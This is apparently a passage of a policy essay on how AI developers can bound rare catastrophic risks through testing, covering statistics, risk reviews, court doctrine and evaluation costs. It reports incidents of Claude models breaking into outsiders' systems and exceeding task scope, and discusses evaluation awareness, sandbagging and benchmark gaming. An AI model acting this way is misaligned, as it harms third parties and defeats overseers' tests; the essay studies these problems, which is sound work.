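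Thirty million trials is only 3% of that model's daily traffic. If each trial were a short question costing one cent, including an automatic check of the answer, the test would cost $300,000, not much more than light testing in the worked case. If each trial were a long task costing $10, the test would cost $300 million, three times as much as deep testing. Developers can therefore afford strong statistical evidence about short answers, but rarely about models that work on their own for hours.

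The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and that evaluators recognise every failure. A million rewordings of one request may provide little more evidence than a single trial. If evaluators recognise only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/*n*.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how a search can miss a failure. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems. The search had missed some transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other incident as severe.

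### Flight software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem long before frontier models existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must have no more than a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give them only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

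Butler and Finelli also checked whether testers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating from how quickly failures became rarer. Using data on six programs, they calculated that it would take 45,000 to 680,000 years to find the last bug that had to be fixed before the software was reliable enough.

They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run quickly. If the software handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take about 16 months instead of a million years. The exception might apply to an AI system that makes a few important decisions a day. It doesn't apply to a chatbot with a billion daily uses, although its developer has far more computers for testing than NASA had.

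RAND researchers Kalra and Paddock (2016) made the same argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show they were at least as safe, which would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone couldn't establish safety before the cars went on sale.

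The probability of the disaster in the worked case is harder to bound, because each release counts as only one trial. If developers had released 100 comparable models without such a disaster, the upper bound on *p* would be 3%, which is 30 times the highest informed estimate. Lowering the bound to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 releases without one.

Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate extremely high reliability that way. The standard is consistent if the tests are only part of the evidence. Tests that find no failures can rule out many ordinary faults and still leave a rare disaster almost as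 likely as before.

### Forecasting from a smaller sample

Simply counting failures wastes information. A model that was never close to giving a dangerous answer and one that nearly gave it both pass the trial. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that difference to predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. Their method has four steps:

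1. Evaluators collect several hundred queries of one type, such as attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. For each query, they measure the "elicitation probability", meaning the chance that the model gives the harmful answer. They can calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, or ask the same question many times and count.
3. They take the ten highest probabilities and fit a line that shows how the highest one rises as the number of queries grows.
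4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect after release.

The line is straight only when evaluators plot −ln(−ln *r*), where *r* is the elicitation probability, against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect this. A straight line means that each tenfold increase in queries divides the exponent of the highest probability by a constant. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries works once in 10^8 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 works once in 10^4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is once in 10^2 attempts for 10,000 queries and once in 10 for 100,000.

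Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72% of forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method underestimated this risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This advantage is important because underestimates give false reassurance.

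The total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If a million queries each have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will. A developer that fixes only the worst prompts could miss most of this risk.

An error of a factor of ten is small when informed estimates of *p* differ by a factor of 1,000, so forecasting is one of the easiest ways to learn more from an existing test. But the experiments extrapolated at most a thousandfold. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires extrapolating a millionfold, and the trend might change before that point.

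The experiments also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and users find new uses for a model. Tests of power-seeking and similar behaviour used multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when doing a real task. Jones and colleagues acknowledge these limits and suggest updating the forecasts after release, when developers can see actual queries. That would help with failures that are harmful only in large numbers, but would come too late if the first failure were disastrous.

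### Common abilities and rare misuse

Dangerous abilities are much easier to detect than rare behaviour. If a model can solve half of a set of hard virology problems, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten in a row. Evaluators therefore need good problems and competent judges more than millions of trials. But these tests can't show how often people will misuse the ability.

Suppose evaluators establish that the model adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. To calculate *p*, they also need to know how many serious attempts there will be while the model is in use. If there will be ten, *p* is about 1 in 1,000. If there is only a 1 in 100 chance that anyone will try, *p* is 1 in a million. In this example, uncertainty about how many serious attempts people will make accounts for the whole range of informed estimates in the worked case, and even a perfect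 test of the model wouldn't narrow that range.

Some of the missing evidence comes from monitoring how people use models after release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. This is direct evidence that some people may be trying, which no virology benchmark could provide. A count of the attempts and a judgement of how serious they were would make it more useful for estimating *p*.

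The danger also depends on whether the safeguards work in everyday use. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The gap lasted eleven months before the company noticed it. A routine check of the filters might have found it, but more tests of the model's biology knowledge couldn't have.

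Uplift trials could also supply some of the missing evidence if they were larger than the laboratory trial with 153 novices. If 6.6% of people finish without AI, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. With 39 sessions each, participants would spend about 100,000 hours in the laboratory in total. That is a lot of work, but it would answer a question that less demanding tests leave open, at least for novices.

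### Conditions nobody has tested

The rule of three does not hold when the trials leave out the conditions that cause the failure. For example, a car that has driven 275 million miles in California may still be unsafe on ice.

In each of Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. The company found these incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one per 120 million. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking on the open internet, so they hardly tested for this danger, and the low rate is weak evidence that the behaviour is extremely rare.

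The UK AI Security Institute found a very different rate when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%) and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, and the model and task differed from those in the other incidents, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, 43 runs under the right conditions revealed more than millions of other runs could have. The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

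People disagree about whether such incidents count against the model or only against the test environment. According to Mowshowitz's summary of criticisms of the company, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. The distinction matters less for deciding what to test, because configuration errors are a normal part of using software and a developer should want to know what its model does when one occurs.

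When elicitation is weak, tests also fail to cover users who are more skilful than the evaluators. More runs with the same prompts won't reveal what such a user could achieve. Evaluators can instead search for the prompts that work best, or train the model further on the task to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Jones and colleagues point out that such searches can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can also miss real dangers if evaluators look in the wrong place.

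### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better in a test because it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A related problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Neither requires an elaborate plan. For example, training that rewards good behaviour in artificial-looking situations could produce a model that behaves well mainly in those.

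Evaluation awareness can make a large sample much less informative. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 30 million trials without harm, only 300,000 are then evidence of how it behaves in real use, so the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials give no bound, however many are run.

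METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misalignment was very low but not negligible. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, since the model might have recognised them as tests. It also noted some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. It recommended studying evaluation awareness more deeply and looking for misaligned reasoning that the model disguises.

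METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is good evidence about common failures, because real tasks don't look like tests. But it is poor evidence about a disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening over a model's whole time in use, because more than 99.9% of models with that risk would also cause no disaster in their first few weeks.

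Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them. If so, a higher score might show only that a model had become better at passing the benchmark, and a longer benchmark of the same type would have the same problem.

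### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR returned to these questions in October 2026, when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It distinguished pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. Anthropic considered unknown, severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment tests. For context-dependent misalignment, it claimed only that the expected harm was low, and the report's limitations include the possibility that such misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

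In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

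The most serious of these criticisms is that the tests may miss dangerous models. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a company's tests would clear 90% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones. Passing the tests then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to about 7%. The company could truthfully report that its model had passed every test and still have learned very little about whether it is dangerous.

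Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. A closer review might have reduced some of their doubts or added to them.

The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited lasts only until a more capable model arrives, and it needs tests that still measure ability, which are becoming scarce. According to the blog post on the August report, models have now reached the ceiling of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research as well. METR examined that part of the report separately, with much more access to unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November,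 METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews suggest that the most trusted reason for thinking current models are safe is also becoming harder to check.

### When another test adds information

A developer deciding whether to pay for another test should ask what result could surprise it. The next table applies this question to some common options.

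| Extra test | What it adds |
| --- | --- |
| The same benchmark again | A more precise score, with the same blind spots |
| Millions of varied queries like those of real users | A lower upper bound on rare behaviour |
| More questions about an ability the model has already shown | Almost nothing |
| A larger uplift trial | How much the ability helps actual people |
| New tools, permissions or faults in the environment | Failures that depend on those conditions |
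| Further training to draw out an ability | Whether an earlier low score was real |

The difference can decide whether a programme is worth its cost. Suppose *p* is 1 in 10,000 in the worked case, and the developer considers running the deep programme twice. If each run had an independent 80% chance of catching a dangerous model, two runs would have a 96% chance. With safeguards that remove 80% of the risk, the extra 16 percentage points would prevent $128 million of expected harm. The second run would cost $100 million, so the Hand formula would require it.

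But the runs aren't independent if they use the same prompts, tools and experts. Most dangerous models that passed the first time would pass again for the same reason, so spending the second $100 million would achieve almost nothing. None of the readings should require it, however much weight they give to safety.

The developer could instead hire a second team with different methods. If that team caught half of the dangerous models that the first one missed, it would raise the share caught by 10 percentage points and prevent $80 million of expected harm. If the second team cost $100 million, the Hand formula would not require hiring it, because the cost exceeds the expected harm prevented, but a disproportion factor of 2 would, because the cost is less than twice that harm.

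A developer can get some evidence of how much two testing teams' blind spots overlap by deliberately training dangerous behaviours into several copies of a model, giving the copies to both teams, and recording which behaviours each team finds. If both teams miss the same ones, the developer should change the methods before paying for more hours of testing.

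## What to do when the probability cannot be estimated

Even excellent tests leave a wide range of values possible for *p*, because they can't measure how many people will try to misuse a model. The developer then has to choose a testing programme without a probability it can defend. When the harm is extreme, using the estimate it finds most likely can be a serious mistake.

### How a small doubt takes over

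Suppose the developer in the worked case is 90% confident that *p* is 1 in a million, and gives the other 10% to the experts who put it at 1 in a thousand. The probability it should act on is the average of the two, weighted by its confidence in each:

0.9 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1/9,900

The combined probability, roughly 1 in 10,000, is about 100 times the estimate the developer believes, and 99% of it comes from the estimate the developer doubts. At that probability, moving from standard to deep testing costs $95 million and prevents $242 million of expected harm, so the Hand formula requires deep testing.

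Suppose there were ten releases like this one. Nine would each cause one expected death and the tenth would cause 1,000, for a total of 1,009. The developer can't tell which release is the tenth, so it has to use the average for each, about 101 expected deaths.

The next table shows how the required programme changes with the weight on the higher estimate.

| Weight on 1 in 1,000 | Average *p* | Hand formula | Disproportion factor of 10 |
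| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | Light | Standard |
| 0.1% | 1 in 500,000 | Standard | Standard |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | Standard | Deep |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | Deep | Deep |

Under the Hand formula, deep testing becomes worthwhile once the weight passes about 4%. The developer therefore only has to judge whether its doubt is above 4%, which is much easier than deciding whether it is 10% or 15%.

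By the same arithmetic, research that established which estimate was right before the developer chose a programme would be worth up to $85 million, because nine times out of ten the developer could settle for light testing. Much of that research would be about potential attackers and the controls on dangerous materials, so other developers could use it too.

One alarming guess can dominate an average. A 1% weight on a 1 in 10 chance of disaster would raise the average to at least 1 in 1,000. The answer therefore depends on whose estimates count, as it does under the British test. The EU courts partly settle that question by refusing to act on purely hypothetical risks.

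### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A developer with a careful calculation behind its low estimate might give the higher one no weight at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is usually a mistake. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

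P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the calculated risk, multiplied by the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the risk if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of a flaw.

A report might calculate a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe, while a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe is then about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. However good the physics, nobody can be sure enough of an argument to justify a probability below 10^-40. Yet a physicist discussing the danger of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider spoke of probabilities that low, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

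The chance of a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider near New York had run for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the safety report its operators relied on, though the corrected risk was still tiny.

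The objection that extra uncertainty could just as well mean the risk is lower is fair for an estimate of 1 in 3, but not for an estimate of 1 in a billion. An estimate that small can be too high by at most 1 in a billion but too low by much more, so a mistake is far more likely to matter if it understates the risk.

Ord and colleagues accept that the most difficult number to estimate is the probability of disaster if the safety argument fails. A bad proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. A collider disaster would need unknown physics, whereas an epidemic started with a model's help would need only a capable model and a capable criminal. If *p* would be 1 in a thousand when the argument fails, the Hand formula lets the developer skip deep testing only if it is at least 96% sure of the argument.

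When the probability of a disaster cannot be estimated, several independent arguments can still provide confidence that it is unlikely. CERN's physicists argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably keep their electric charge unless current physics was wrong, and that if they did survive, similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covers the case where the earlier ones fail. An AI developer might argue that its model lacks the ability to cause the harm, that its filters would block dangerous requests, and that DNA-synthesis companies would refuse orders for dangerous sequences. If each argument had an independent 10% chance of failing, all three would fail in only 1 case in 1,000. But one skilled attacker might defeat several of these defences, so the true figure could be much higher.

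### The dismal theorem

The worked case fixes the loss at a million deaths. If nobody knows how large the loss could be, the problem gets worse. The economist Martin Weitzman showed this with a result he called the dismal theorem, which Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, derives roughly as follows:

1. Researchers don't know how widely future outcomes could vary, so they estimate the spread from a limited number of observations.
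2. The true spread may be larger than their estimate. To allow for this, they must give extreme outcomes more probability than a bell curve would. The distribution then has a "fat tail", meaning that probability falls slowly as disasters get worse.
3. An extra dollar matters more to people who have lost nearly everything. In the formula economists usually use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
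4. Towards the worst outcomes, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability falls. Adding up value times probability over all outcomes gives an infinite total, so in theory almost any sacrifice today would be worth making to secure a little consumption in the future.

More observations don't remove the problem, because the worst disasters hardly ever appear in the data.

The rarest disasters can account for most of the expected deaths. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes a disaster five times less likely. Disasters that kill 1,000 people then cause one expected death, those that kill 10,000 cause two, and those that kill 100,000 cause four, so the total keeps growing until the largest disaster kills everyone. If each tenfold increase made a disaster 20 times less likely, these three sizes would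 cause 1, 0.5 and 0.25 expected deaths, and the total across all sizes would never exceed two.

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer is useless for policy, so he set a minimum level of consumption based on how much society values its own survival. The answer is then finite but depends heavily on that value, which no experiment can settle. If survival is worth 1,000 times a year's consumption per person, his formula implies that society should give up 83% of consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. If survival is worth 100 times a year's consumption, the figure is 33%.

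In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the climate economist William Nordhaus replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. He gives the example of an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original formula, society should pay even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody would accept that, so it makes more sense to treat total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

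Under Weitzman's dismal theorem, a fat-tailed risk produces an infinite expected loss only if the tail is very fat or people are very averse to risk. Nordhaus examined large falls in countries' output since 1950 and found that the theorem would hold only with a risk-aversion coefficient of about 4 or more, twice the value Weitzman used. That evidence is weaker for AI, because the record contains wars and depressions but no disaster caused by a frontier model.

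Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem contains no policies. Even if the total expected loss is enormous, a precaution is worth only the part of that loss it prevents.

His most useful suggestion for a regulator is to repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer disasters included. When planners decide how close to a fault line people may build, they can consider earthquakes that strike once a century, then once in 1,000 years, then once in 10,000. They can stop when including rarer earthquakes no longer changes the safe distance, but if the distance keeps growing, ordinary cost-benefit analysis has failed.

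In the worked case, the regulator could add a 10% chance that an epidemic would kill 100 million people instead of one million. The expected loss would rise about elevenfold but remain finite, and deep testing would become worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1 in 275,000 instead of 1 in 25,000. In the published version of the paper, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus concludes that no universal rule determines when cost-benefit analysis applies. A reasonable substitute is to check whether the answer converges as more extreme outcomes are included.

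### How American courts treat remote disasters

American judges have faced similar uncertainty about chemicals and nuclear plants, and have reached different answers under different statutes.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act lets a federal agency, OSHA, set "reasonably necessary or appropriate" safety standards for workplaces. In the 1970s, OSHA cut the limit for benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to one. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case. The Environmental Law Reporter's summary describes the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million as sketchy at best.

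Four of the nine justices supported the leading opinion, which held that OSHA must first find a significant risk. It contrasted a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water, which is clearly not significant, with a 1 in a thousand chance of dying from regularly inhaling petrol vapour, which might well be. OSHA didn't have to calculate an exact probability and could use cautious assumptions, but it couldn't assume that less benzene was always better.

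This test suits a hazard that many workers breathe every day. It fits the worked case badly, as do the British limits on individual risk, because each person's chance of harm looks trivial when the danger is spread across the whole world.

The other leading cases apply the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major actions but doesn't forbid harmful ones. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation, and an appeals court had faulted it for not letting the boards consider the uncertainty (McChesney, *Vermont Yankee Revisited*, 1983).

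In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to Ballotpedia's summary, the NRC had disclosed the scientific uncertainty and estimated the potential risks conservatively. The justices held that courts should be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". This deference gives a regulator room to act on uncertain evidence about AI, but also room to decide that the danger is negligible.

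Later courts were stricter about agencies that refused to study a danger. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), residents near California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant wanted the NRC to consider a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for used fuel. The NRC argued, among other things, that nobody could quantify the risk. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument because an agency can assess a risk in words when it has no number, and because the NRC was already spending heavily on protection against the attacks it called too speculative to study.

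In 2009 the Third Circuit disagreed, in a case about renewing the licence of New Jersey's Oyster Creek nuclear plant. It held that NEPA covers only effects with a reasonably close causal link to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist attack breaks that link. It added that the NRC had already studied the likely consequences of sabotage. The dispute matters for AI because many of the worst scenarios also depend on a criminal. But the causal link is closer for AI, because a model might help somebody make a weapon, whereas a licence doesn't help terrorists attack a plant.

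*New York v. NRC* (2012) gives the clearest rule. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had decided that plants could safely store used fuel for decades after their licences expired, partly because a fire in a storage pool was very unlikely. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the agency also had to examine how bad a fire would be, unless the probability was effectively zero. The NRC then did a fuller study, which the same court upheld in 2016.

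None of these statutes governs what an AI developer must test, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. The NEPA cases are still the more useful comparison, because an order to test a model resembles a duty to study a danger more than a limit on benzene. If the rule in *New York v. NRC* applied to developers, they couldn't refuse to examine a possible epidemic merely because it was unlikely.

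### Putting numbers on AI risk

Some researchers are trying to narrow the range for *p* by breaking it into parts. They describe a scenario, such as a criminal gang attacking a company with ransomware, and estimate how often people will try it, how likely each attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a successful attempt would do. They then repeat the estimate assuming the attackers have the model's help. Where data are missing, they ask experts, for example in a Delphi study, where the experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and revise. A computer can then draw thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges to show how uncertain the result is.

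Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, used this approach to compare the capability thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their basic formula for each type of attack is:

expected harm = number of attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One way to estimate the extra harm from a model is to subtract the harm that would happen without AI and adjust for how widely the developer releases the model. One phishing estimate assumes 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. If 12% of the extra attempts succeed and each successful attempt costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion a year.

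Across ten types of cyberattack, they get the following totals for extra harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Who can use the model | Central estimate | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 135.8 | 27.2 to 271.6 |
| Any customer, through a public interface | 67.9 | 13.6 to 135.8 |
| Any customer, with safety filters | 39.3 | 7.9 to 78.7 |
| Vetted customers only | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.63 |

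The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the current cost of cybercrime, which Anterola and colleagues take to be $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The true uncertainty is much wider, because they chose most of the other inputs as illustrations, including the figures for how well vetting keeps criminals out, and left out the help AI gives defenders.

The attack success rate, a key input, also depends on the estimation method. Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 runs, which suggests a 60% success rate. Multiplying estimates for each stage of a similar attack gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the public-interface total only to about $52 billion, because most of the estimated harm comes from phishing and other common crimes.

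The model is therefore quite good evidence that wide release matters. But its total comes largely from millions of small frauds, so it is poor evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, such as one attack that shuts down a country's hospitals.

Anterola and colleagues could not estimate the probability of an attack with biological weapons, because sophisticated attacks have been too rare to provide a record against which to check an estimate. No existing test is hard enough for current models, validated by outsiders, and broad enough to cover the whole route from planning to release. They suggest that experts estimate how much a model helps at each stage, particularly the physical and practical stages that would stop most attackers. Stronger safeguards might then become compulsory if the model doubled the chance of success in the more worrying simulations.

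This would be an improvement, because two biologists who disagree about *p* could find out whether they disagree about the number of attackers or about laboratory skill. But it won't necessarily narrow the range. If *p* is the product of three numbers, each uncertain by a factor of ten, *p* is still uncertain by a factor of 1,000.

Insurers need such estimates too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, found that formal catastrophe scenarios for AI still need to be developed. They suggest using performance tests to help price ordinary failures of AI agents, but think the most extreme risks will need special arrangements, such as a shared fund for developers or government support.

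### Could a tiny chance justify any cost?

If a small doubt can justify $100 million of testing, a critic may object that it can justify any amount. Someone could claim that a model might kill all 8 billion people. At $10 million a life, even a 1 in a billion chance of that is an expected loss of $80 million. If the claim also covers 1,000 future people for each person alive today, the loss becomes $80 billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger talks Pascal out of his wallet by promising an implausible but enormous reward.

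*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are far from tiny. This is a good answer for the worked case, where even the lowest informed estimate is 1 in a million. It is less convincing when there is little evidence for a danger, because a critic can say that the claimed probability is itself implausible.

Ord and colleagues add that most fears about far-fetched dangers cancel out, because avoiding an action seems just as likely to cause disaster as taking it. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but the same is true of not dropping it. This argument doesn't apply to a model with a known route to harm, which is a good reason to require a plausible route before spending money on testing.

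A finite loss also limits how much spending on tests the Hand formula can justify. If *p* is 1 in a thousand in the worked case, the expected harm is $10 billion and safeguards can remove at most 80% of it, so no test could be worth more than $8 billion.

Weitzman objected to setting small, uncertain probabilities to zero, and the objection is strong for AI. Some people would prefer a probability floor, a firmer limit below which everyone may ignore a risk. A floor is simple and saves experts from investigating fanciful risks, but it lets small risks add up. If the floor were 1 in a million per model, developers could release 1,000 models that each carried a 1 in 2 million risk, and together impose a risk of about 1 in 2,000. A floor also requires the developer to show that *p* lies below it, which nobody can do when the probability is unknown.

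Capping the loss avoids that problem, but the threshold for deep testing then depends heavily on the cap. Deep testing is worthwhile above a probability of 1 in 25,000 if the cap is a million deaths, and above about 1 in 200 million if the cap is everyone now alive. A regulator that uses a cap should say which deaths it has left out and why.

The best check is to compare the testing with other uses of the money. When two precautions reduce the same risk, the developer can compare them without knowing *p*. Suppose the $95 million for the step from standard to deep testing could instead pay for better screening of DNA orders, which would reduce *p* by 40%. The step to deep testing reduces the risk by only 24 percentage points, so screening is the better purchase whether *p* is 1 in a million or 1 in a thousand.

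The developer would still need an estimate of *p* to decide whether to buy both better screening and deep testing. Better screening would leave less risk for deep testing to remove, so adding deep testing would be worthwhile only if the original *p* was above about 1 in 15,000. A developer that puts 90% probability on a *p* of 1 in a million and 10% on 1 in a thousand has an average estimate of about 1 in 10,000, so it should pay for both.

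## Which costs count, and whether rivals' conduct matters

A developer that has settled on a value for *p* still has to decide which costs to weigh against it. The worked case gives each programme a single cost, but the $100 million for deep testing combines losses to the developer, its customers and the public. EU law and the four readings differ on which of these losses count.

### Computing power, experts and secrets

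Running tests on a computer is cheap by a frontier developer's standards. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through a common set of programming tasks costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and a more demanding set can cost over $2,200. Reliable results cost more, because a model that completes a task once may fail the next time. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that success on customer-service tasks can drop from 60% in a single run to 25% when the model must succeed consistently over eight runs. It also describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model, which is less than a fifth of the cost of light testing in the worked case.

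Costs rise when evaluators need more than computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, wanted to build a harder hacking test from serious, unpublished software flaws. He said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that such flaws can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, partly because the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. A test with 20 flaws could cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

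Experts are also expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), which compared AI models with human specialists on AI research tasks, put the average cost of a human attempt at $9,123, including salary at $119 an hour. The best model cost $282 per attempt. Developers could save a lot by letting models do more of the testing, at least for work on a computer. But somebody has to check one model's assessment of another, and few people can judge whether advice about growing a virus would work in a laboratory. These experts' salaries understate the value of their time, because while they test one model they can't test another.

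Outside evaluators may also need to see a developer's secrets. Anthropic gives external reviewers a nearly complete version of its risk reports but forbids them to publish details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. This protects most of the information's commercial value and weakens the review only slightly. A contract is less effective against theft, because each outside team with deep access gives thieves another target, and a store of unpublished software flaws would be valuable to steal. A test can also harm people who never agreed to take part, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

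### Delay

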